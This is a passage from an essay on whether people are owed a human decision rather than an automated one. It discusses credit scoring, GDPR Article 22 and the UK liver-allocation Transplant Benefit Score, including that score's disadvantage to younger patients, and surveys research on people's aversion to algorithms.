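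Huq accepts that Taylor needed help but doubts that a right to human review would reduce mistakes overall. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew, nearly doubling by one estimate. Studies have found that probation officers made risk assessments less accurate by overriding them. Studies of doctors who check an AI system's advice have had similar findings. Huq expects human review to help undeserving applicants, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, as well as deserving ones. Wealthier and better-educated people may be the most likely to appeal, and a reviewer can't easily tell an honest story from a false one. He would rather correct the faulty records and improve the system for everyone.

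His argument is a good reason not to rely on appeals to catch mistakes, but a less convincing reason to deny them. Taylor couldn't wait for a better database, and somebody has to hear from people like her to find out that the database is faulty. Huq allows that individual reviews could help diagnose such faults. A bank could also limit reviews to claims it can check, such as a mistaken identity or a debt already repaid, so that applicants would have less to gain from a sad story.

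### Huq on individual treatment and social power

Some people object that a machine doesn't give reasons or treat them as individuals. Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that automated decisions do have reasons, which the designers built into the system beforehand. Such reasons may be harder for an official to twist in a particular case.

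Huq answers the complaint about individuals with the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Without looking, you can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now. But a friend who looks at it has a different kind of evidence, because if the screen weren't blue, she wouldn't believe that it was. Huq accepts that this difference can matter when the state holds people responsible for what they have done. If it punished people because of the odds, they would have less reason to obey the law, since obeying it wouldn't change the odds. But he thinks statistics are an acceptable basis for predictions, and human judgment relies on generalisations too.

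Lending fits his answer well because nobody can see in advance whether the applicant will repay. One objection is that repayment is too hard to predict. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* lists default on a car loan among outcomes that depend partly on people's own choices. It cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think predictions of how people's lives will turn out are unreliable and ethically problematic. But a score can still be useful to a lender, as it can to a parole board, even if it doesn't reveal what any particular person will do.

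Huq's last group of reasons concerns harm to society. Keeping humans involved might slow a government that wants to use force, stop officials from trusting machines too much, or let the law develop as judges meet new cases. Machine learning may also give more power to states and large companies, which have the most data. Huq shares some of these worries but thinks an individual right is a poor remedy. Separate requests for review from loan applicants will not make a credit agency less powerful, but regular audits or breaking up large companies might.

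### A right to a better machine

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Statisticians call a score calibrated if, among people it gives a 10% chance of default, about 10% do default. This is a weak requirement by itself. If 10% of all applicants default, a program that gives everyone a 10% chance is calibrated but no help in choosing among them. Under Huq's broader definition, the system must not rely on flawed data, must perform as well as the industry's standards require, and must respect privacy, equality and due process. He leaves much of the detail to later work.

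People like Catherine Taylor would gain a great deal from this right if governments enforced it, because agencies would have to find and correct faults that affect thousands of people. It would also help people who never appeal. But if the bank's 22% estimate was sound, the right would give the woman who wants the car no new grounds for complaint.

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), law professor Cary Coglianese reviews Huq's article and agrees that people should demand better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He points out that eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and customers who have used this service are more likely to return than those who have never had a dispute. He thinks many people might prefer automated government to waiting years for a human decision, and may one day claim a right to a machine decision.

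The eBay example shows that people can be happy with an automated decision about a small purchase, but they may feel differently when they could lose a home. Coglianese's suggestion about a future right is more interesting. Until the US outlawed the practice in 1974, lenders commonly refused married women credit in their own names. These women would have had good reason to prefer a program that didn't ask about their sex or their husbands. But their complaint would have been about the lender's prejudice, and a fair loan officer could also have resolved it.

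### Has the legal right failed?

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, is more concerned with how the right works in practice. In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), he argues that a single rule can't suit consumer finance, healthcare, public services and employment. National regulators and courts have applied Article 22 inconsistently, and he thinks the SCHUFA ruling added to the confusion. A lender may now have to work out how heavily it can rely on a score before the score counts as a decision. Lazcoz and de Hert had already called Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right" in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (2022).

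That description now looks too strong. The Dutch authority fined Uber in 2026 for suspending drivers automatically, which shows that regulators can enforce limits on automated decisions. But one fine against a large company doesn't show that these limits have helped many ordinary applicants.

In a 2026 paper, *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl considers the right's aims, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He would replace it with human involvement at other stages. If this were applied to a bank, people "before the loop" might include customers who help decide what data a score may use. People "after the loop" would hear challenges to individual refusals, and people "above the loop" would regularly check the whole system's effects. He would still ban the automation of some decisions, such as ending someone's employment.

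Adams-Prassl and Huq therefore disagree about appeals. Huq thinks a right to individual review may do more harm than good, while Adams-Prassl wants people to be able to challenge decisions, as long as lawmakers don't expect one human in the loop to solve every problem. Adams-Prassl's approach suits lending better, because a bank can automate the ordinary cases and a wrongly refused applicant doesn't have to wait for the next audit. But a right that works badly as law may still reflect a moral claim. Laws against adultery also work badly, yet most people still think spouses have moral obligations to each other.

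### Someone who can answer for the reasons

The philosopher John Tasioulas defends human decisions on moral grounds in "Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics" (2022), arguing that people can reasonably care about how others reach a decision as well as about its result. A patient may want only the most accurate reading of a scan, but a defendant may also want a judge who can take responsibility for the sentence and answer for the reasons behind it. On this view, a program can produce reasons but can't take responsibility for them.

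A talk advertised by OxTalks, Oxford University's events listing, set out three possible foundations for the right. The first is human dignity. The second is the desire to be judged by an agent who can understand and explain moral reasons, which is close to Tasioulas's view and to the five-step argument. The third is that human decisions are part of certain democratic values and help people exercise them.

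Dignity is hard to rely on by itself. Huq notes that US Supreme Court justices have used the word in five different senses, and he shows how a human decision can be more humiliating than a machine's. Anyone who appeals to dignity has to say what it requires, and the answer may simply be practical consideration.

The appeal to democracy works better for courts and welfare agencies than for banks. Citizens may want fellow citizens to exercise the state's power over them, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue about juries. But a bank doesn't govern its applicants, and few people think citizens should help decide who gets its loans.

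The remaining demand is for an agent who grasps moral reasons. The talk's speaker warned that a right to such an agent may give people "considerably more than we bargained for". A loan applicant with that right could object to a loan officer who merely reads off a score, or to a human manager's fixed rule against lending to anyone who has missed three payments. If those decisions are acceptable, a defender of the right needs to explain why the same rule becomes objectionable when software applies it. The speaker also suggested that broader principles of justice might often achieve more than an individual right.

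### Whether Huq answers the argument from consideration

Huq mostly responds to other arguments. A bank could assess the applicant accurately, let her present her side and study every detail of her case, and still give her no practical consideration.

His reply about mercy comes closer but still fails. Mercy would be something the bank had no duty to give. An applicant who asks for practical consideration is asking the bank to take her need for the car into account, which it can do and still refuse the loan.

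Huq comes closest to the argument when he says that designers build reasons into a system beforehand, which challenges step 4, the claim that designers' consideration can't fill the gap. The bank's designers chose to refuse everyone above a 19% risk because of what the bank would gain or lose. They could have asked how refusals affect people who need a car for work, and raised the limit for them. That would be practical consideration for a group, and it might be all that a lender owes for a routine loan. But Huq says only that the reasons exist, and doesn't discuss whether an applicant has a claim to have someone weigh them in her own case.

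He also concedes that machines should not make decisions with an ethical element, now or in the foreseeable future. This is close to the conclusion of the five-step argument, so the two sides disagree mainly about which decisions have one. Huq treats bail and parole as predictions, but a prediction can't determine how great a risk of reoffending justifies keeping someone in prison. In lending, the 22% is a prediction, but setting the limit at 19% is a choice about whose losses matter. Someone who thinks this is partly an ethical choice can accept most of what Huq says about prediction and still want a moral agent to make that choice.

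His evidence still affects how much weight to give the reason for having a human decide. If using loan officers instead of the score would lead to many more people being wrongly refused, those people's interests count too, and could easily outweigh one applicant's claim to have a person consider her.

### What a private lender owes

Some people will say that a bank owes an applicant only an accurate assessment and fair terms. She has no right to its money, much of which belongs to its depositors. If a stranger asked you for £4,000, you could refuse without explaining yourself or thinking for long about his needs.

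British rules already require lenders to consider whether repaying would harm the borrower, as well as whether they will get their money back. Her interests therefore count in the decision, although usually as a reason to refuse. A default could leave her with larger debts and no car, so an officer who cared about her might turn her down for her own sake. She could answer that the risk is hers to take, since losing her job would be worse.

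Giving her interests enough weight to change the result would cost the bank £82 on average. If a bank did this for everyone just above the limit, it would have to charge other borrowers more or accept lower profits. It is hard to show that a lender must do so. But considering her need doesn't commit the bank to lending, so it may cost only the officer's time, which is £10 for a 20-minute review at £30 an hour.

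A lender's being private weakens the duty but doesn't remove it. Huq had reasons for discussing only the state, which can take away people's liberty or basic income and is the main target of the American law he examines. But a private employer can still wrong someone by dismissing her thoughtlessly, and people owe recognition respect to one another, just as governments owe it to them. It usually matters more that a loan applicant, unlike someone dealing with the state, can go elsewhere. If five banks use different methods, a refusal by one does her little harm, and she has little reason to insist that a human make the decision. But if all five rely on the same credit agency's score, she has nowhere else to go, and the agency has a kind of power over her that she would normally expect only a government to have.

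So a lender can reasonably automate approvals and most refusals, provided that an applicant can ask for a person who will read her explanation and has the authority to lend. The British rules and the new EU directive offer roughly this, but neither ensures that the reviewer will treat her need as a reason to lend. The EU directive may even stop the reviewer from considering her illness.

The case for having a human decide becomes stronger once the bank has lent her the money. Suppose she repays the loan for a year and then loses her job. The lender can give her three months to find a new job or repossess the car she needs to get to interviews. By then it has dealt with her for a year, the harm is much easier to foresee, and she can't take the debt to another lender as easily as she could have taken her application. A score may help estimate whether she will catch up, but a person should also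 consider what losing the car would do to her before the lender repossesses it.

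## Allocating donated organs

Most donated livers can save only one patient, and another may die waiting. Since 2018 the UK has used a formula to decide which adult gets the first offer of many of these livers. Doctors, statisticians and patient groups discussed for years what the formula should achieve, and nobody designed it to save money. It is therefore a good test of step 4 of the five-step argument, which claims that practical consideration from a system's designers can't replace consideration of each person.

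### How the score ranks two patients

Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers used to go to transplant centres according to where the donor was, and each centre then chose among its patients by need. The new scheme has a single national list for livers from donors who died of a brain injury. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, offers these livers first to the most urgent cases, such as people whose liver has suddenly failed. For most other adults, the order depends on the Transplant Benefit Score.

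NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score* defines the score as a patient's predicted survival over five years with a particular donated liver, minus their predicted survival over five years on the waiting list. Each prediction is an average, so a patient with an even chance of dying after exactly one year or living through all five would have a predicted survival of three years. The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood test results, and six about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

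Suppose a donated liver would suit either of two patients. The computer predicts that Martin, who is 63, would live for 9 of the next 60 months without a transplant and 52 with this liver. His score is the difference, 43. For Priya, who is 29, it predicts 28 months without a transplant and 52 with one, so she scores 24. Martin gets the offer, and Priya gets it only if his surgeon turns it down and nobody else ranks above her.

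The NHS considered three goals for allocation, according to the charity British Liver Trust. Ranking by *need* puts the sickest patients first, ranking by *utility* favours those who will live longest after a transplant, and ranking by *benefit* favours those who stand to gain the most extra life from one. These rankings can put different patients first. In 2014 a working group, not the statisticians alone, recommended benefit because it takes account of both need and utility.

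### Why younger patients lost out

Priya loses because the computer stops counting after five years. Suppose she would live three years without a transplant and 35 with one, while Martin would live nine months without one and 15 years with one. Over their whole lives, she would gain 32 years and he about 14.

There is still a good argument for offering the liver to Martin. Without it, he will probably die within a year, while Priya can wait for another, and if she gets one in time, both will live. But this argument depends on her getting one. If somebody as ill as Martin joins the list every week, she may wait until she is just as ill, or too ill for surgery.

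In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues blame the score's five-year limit. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's predicted survival with a new liver is about four and a half years. The score therefore mostly measures how soon people will die without a transplant, although predicting survival after it was supposed to be the score's main advantage.

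Researchers tested the effect of age by calculating scores for 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. By the usual measures of liver disease, patients over 60 were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49, but their median score was 1,317 days, compared with 706 for the younger group. Some older patients could score high enough to make a liver offer likely while their disease was still too mild to meet the normal threshold for a transplant, whereas many younger patients had to become severely ill first.

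In 2023 the Financial Times reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had learned by accident that the score existed. When she asked for an explanation, health officials repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. A web app that a surgeon had built to calculate the score showed her how much her age counted against her. One liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. These figures show that the specialist's claim was too strong, but they don't show that younger patients had a fair chance. Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info, so the score did not create the whole problem.

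NHS Blood and Transplant has so far changed other parts of the score. In October 2022 it updated the estimates behind the predictions, partly to help people with liver cancer. In May 2023, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. The remedy for age came later and is still incomplete. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, reported in its response, *NLOS*, that a 2025 review recommended a new scheme not use age as an unadjusted factor. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work to implement it would follow.

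### Has somebody already considered every patient?

A defender of the formula can say that the people who designed it gave Martin and Priya practical consideration years before either fell ill. They treated every patient's interest in staying alive as a reason, asked what to do when those interests conflict, and chose an answer they were prepared to defend. They may even have done this better than a doctor could at the bedside, because they didn't know whom their choice would favour.

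This seems right about the choice between need, utility and benefit, but the five-year limit is more doubtful. In 2015 a patient group warned through official channels that the limit would undercount what young adults stood to gain. "Younger patients have not yet had the chance to live their lives," it wrote. The committee could have answered that saving the people closest to death mattered more, but Narayanan and colleagues can't tell why nobody acted on the warning. They report that the developers chose five years because longer records were not readily available. That reason may excuse an imperfect formula, but it isn't a judgment about what young patients are owed.

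The score's treatment of cancer patients is a clearer failure. For most of its first three years, the formula predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it, so people with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The developers had built separate statistical models for patients with and without cancer, and didn't intend the effect of combining them. Nobody had weighed the cancer patients' claims and decided that they should wait.

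Designers can therefore give people consideration in advance only as far as they understand what their system will do to them and can justify it to those who lose by it. This is demanding but possible. If the designers of the new scheme look at its effects on 29-year-olds, hear their objections and decide on a fair balance, Priya will have had much of what she is owed according to the five-step argument. Step 4 is too strong if it is inconsistent with this.

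The argument is more convincing for a patient nobody foresaw. Suppose Ruth, who is 41, has a failing liver and an inflammation that is destroying her eyesight. The only drug that would save her sight is too dangerous with her liver disease, but she could take it after a transplant. Her doctors expect her to be blind in six months. The score counts survival but not sight, so she ranks well below Martin. The committee weighed some patients' months of life against others', but never considered how many months would justify letting somebody go blind.

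The committee might reply that it deliberately considered only survival, because if doctors could plead special circumstances, the most persuasive doctors would get livers for their patients. This is a familiar argument for rules over discretion. It is a serious one, and it shows some concern for patients whose doctors are less persuasive. But it is a reason for refusing to hear any such plea, whether Ruth stood to lose her sight or something trivial, so nobody has yet treated her blindness itself as a reason for anything.

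Considering it wouldn't necessarily mean giving Ruth the liver. A welfare officer who cancels a debt spends a little public money, but if a doctor moves Ruth up the list, Martin may die. He is a decision-subject too, and a fair hearing for Ruth has to include his claim.

### What clinicians can still decide

Doctors choose who joins the waiting list, and they have considerable room for judgment. For example, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2026) tells them to look at a patient's history of drinking, but says that no single risk factor for relapse rules out a transplant. Past drinking is treated as evidence of whether the patient will damage the new liver, not as a fault to punish. A patient who falls outside the listed conditions can go to a national appeals panel, on which each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, though the centre making the appeal can't vote.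 The panel approved 128 of the 149 appeals it received between 2011 and 2020. Approval only puts a patient on the waiting list, and Ruth is already on it.

A surgeon can also decline an offer. The centre has 45 minutes to reply, and the surgeon must weigh the risks of this liver against the risk of waiting for another. Surgeons often decline. Among patients who were offered livers by name, the median number of offers was two, and one patient had 34. But a centre can accept a named offer only for that patient. If Martin's surgeon thinks the liver is wrong for him, she can't give it to Ruth in the next bed unless the scheme offers it to Ruth.

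Ruth's best hope may be a liver from a donor who died when their heart stopped. These livers go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient. They accounted for about a quarter of the UK's liver transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. PSC Support calls them a lifeline for some of its members, because doctors can take account of a patient's suffering, which the score leaves out. But these livers are also roughly twice as likely to fail, so Ruth would have to accept a greater risk to have her situation considered.

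She has no such hearing for the other livers. Meredith found that doctors couldn't override the score and patients couldn't appeal against it. The 2025 review recommended an appeals process, and PSC Support wants it introduced immediately. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), charities also asked for quality of life to count in deciding who gets the next liver.

A fast and impartial formula could still allow an appeal if a panel heard it before any particular liver arrived. Doctors from other centres could read about Ruth's eyes and decide whether to add a fixed number of points to her score. They wouldn't know that Martin might lose out, so they couldn't favour either patient over the other. But they would know that somebody might, and would have to think Ruth's reason strong enough to justify that. The computer could then rank everyone as usual when a liver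 became available at three in the morning.

### Strangers and tragic choices

The best argument for a formula is that patients on a waiting list are strangers with equal claims, and people are bad at treating them that way. In the early 1960s a hospital in Seattle had too few kidney machines, so a committee of seven local people chose which patients would live. Its members considered each candidate attentively, as a person, but many of their reasons were bad. They took account of income, marriage, education and even churchgoing, and so tended to favour people who resembled themselves.

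Doctors face a different difficulty because they owe loyalty to their own patients. Martin would be right to worry if his surgeon were also trying to be fair to a stranger in another city. A national formula lets her advocate for him within the rules while somebody else is responsible for fairness. In organ allocation, helping one patient means denying another, which is true of few other decisions that people insist a human make. A judge, for example, can shorten a burglar's sentence without lengthening another defendant's.

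John Danaher offers another argument in "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022). He thinks that when every option is morally wrong in some way, people can pretend that there was a right answer, accept the guilt, or hand the choice to somebody else. All three responses have drawbacks. People who accept the guilt may suffer badly over a choice they couldn't avoid, and handing the choice to another person only moves the suffering. Handing it to a machine may sometimes be better, because nobody then has to bear the guilt. Danaher therefore welcomes some of the responsibility gaps that other philosophers want to close.

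Choosing between Martin and Priya may well be tragic in this sense, and neither of them would probably gain anything from a surgeon losing sleep over it. But the formula doesn't remove the choice, because a committee still had to decide whether the danger to Martin mattered more than the decades Priya would lose. Its members can answer for that decision. The score also makes it easy to pretend that there was a right answer. The computer calculates the score to five decimal places, although few patients stay on the list for more than two years and statisticians had to estimate much of what would happen to them after that. A doctor who tells Priya that the liver went to "the patient who would benefit most" hides how much the result depended on a limit somebody chose.

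### A duty to use the better system

*Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. Lobel observes that lawmakers insist on a human most often when the stakes are highest, even where machines do better, and accuses them of a double standard. Lobel also argues that the law should sometimes forbid humans to intervene. Lobel's model is aviation, where planes may fly as little as 1,000 feet above one another if they are on autopilot.

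If a formula saved 30 more patients a year than doctors' judgment, this duty would be hard to reject, because 30 deaths would outweigh the reason against automation. The evidence for the UK scheme is less clear. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it saves more lives than the old system, but suspect that much of the gain came from better measurement of need or from sharing livers nationally. In NHS Blood and Transplant's figures, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before 2018. The yearly figure has since ranged from 6% to 12%, over a period that includes the pandemic.

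Lobel also assumes agreement about what counts as doing better. Everyone wants planes not to collide, but people disagree about whether livers should be allocated by need, utility or benefit. A duty to use the better system doesn't settle that disagreement, so a moral agent still has to choose the goal. Once the goal is settled, the duty has real force, and it might extend beyond ranking patients. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, from a Canadian hospital network, describes a group of AI agents that simulated a transplant selection committee and accurately identified patients likely to benefit. Such a system could one day make some of the judgments doctors now make about who joins the list.

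Forbidding humans to intervene is harder to defend. The rigid score prevented favouritism, but it also left Meredith's doctors unable to do anything about a fault she could demonstrate. But Lobel wants people to compare how easily they can detect the failures of machines and humans, and Meredith could demonstrate this one only because the score was a formula. She could enter her details in the app and see how her age affected the result, while nobody could have rerun the Seattle committee's decision with a patient's age changed.

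### What people prefer

Early experiments found that people disliked machines making moral decisions. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in "People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions" (2018), covering choices in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred human decision-makers, even when the machine's decision turned out well, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to giving advice, or describing it as more expert, reduced the aversion somewhat but didn't reliably remove it.

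In "Medical AI and Human Dignity" (2022), Paul Formosa and colleagues had each participant read about a human or an AI making either a diagnosis or a decision about scarce medical resources, with a good or bad outcome for the patient. Participants generally preferred the human and found the AI dehumanising. But when judging whether the patient had been treated with respect, they cared more about who decided in the diagnosis cases and more about the outcome in the resource cases. A patient who is passed over for a liver may care little whether a human or an AI ranked the candidates.

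Both studies came before most people had used a chatbot, and later results are mixed. In 2023 Max Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues ran a pilot survey of 172 people in Britain about using AI to allocate livers. About 69% found it acceptable, and they valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency in a decision-maker more than empathy. But the survey was small, and answering questions online is very different from waiting for a liver. In four studies with 2,604 participants, published in 2025, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people still trusted moral advice less when it came from an AI, especially if the advice was to do the most good overall, which is close to what a benefit score does. People may therefore accept AI for applying a rule about livers but distrust its moral advice.

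In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) help to separate the mistakes behind such preferences from the values behind them. They think preferring a human looks like a serious mistake when the algorithm is known to do better, may or may not be a mistake when nobody knows which is better, and seems sensible when people do better. They say some people prefer a human because they don't know why algorithms perform well, or because they forgive a doctor's error more readily than a computer's. Others believe experts know things an algorithm leaves out, want to keep control, or object morally to a machine judging them.

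Ignorance and uneven forgiveness are poor reasons for wanting a surgeon to choose. Ruth is right that doctors know something extra, because the score leaves out her eyesight, though other patients who believe this may be wrong. Adding eyesight to the formula would meet her complaint. But a moral objection to being judged by a machine may persist even when there is evidence that the machine performs better, as Bigman and Gray's participants suggest. Sunstein and Gaffe allow that algorithms may have costs and benefits beyond accuracy. A strongly felt objection can still be unsound, so it needs the support of an argument like the one about practical consideration.

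A preference for human decision-makers, even a mistaken one, can lead to deaths if it makes people less willing to donate. In the British survey, about 73% said that AI allocation would not make them less likely to donate their organs. If even a few of the others withdrew as donors, health officials would have reason to keep doctors visibly involved. A patient's preference carries less weight here than it would for a loan or a diagnosis, because it can also harm other patients. Ruth might want a doctor to make the final choice, even with a formula that counted her sight. If doctors chose less well than the formula, Martin might die as a result.
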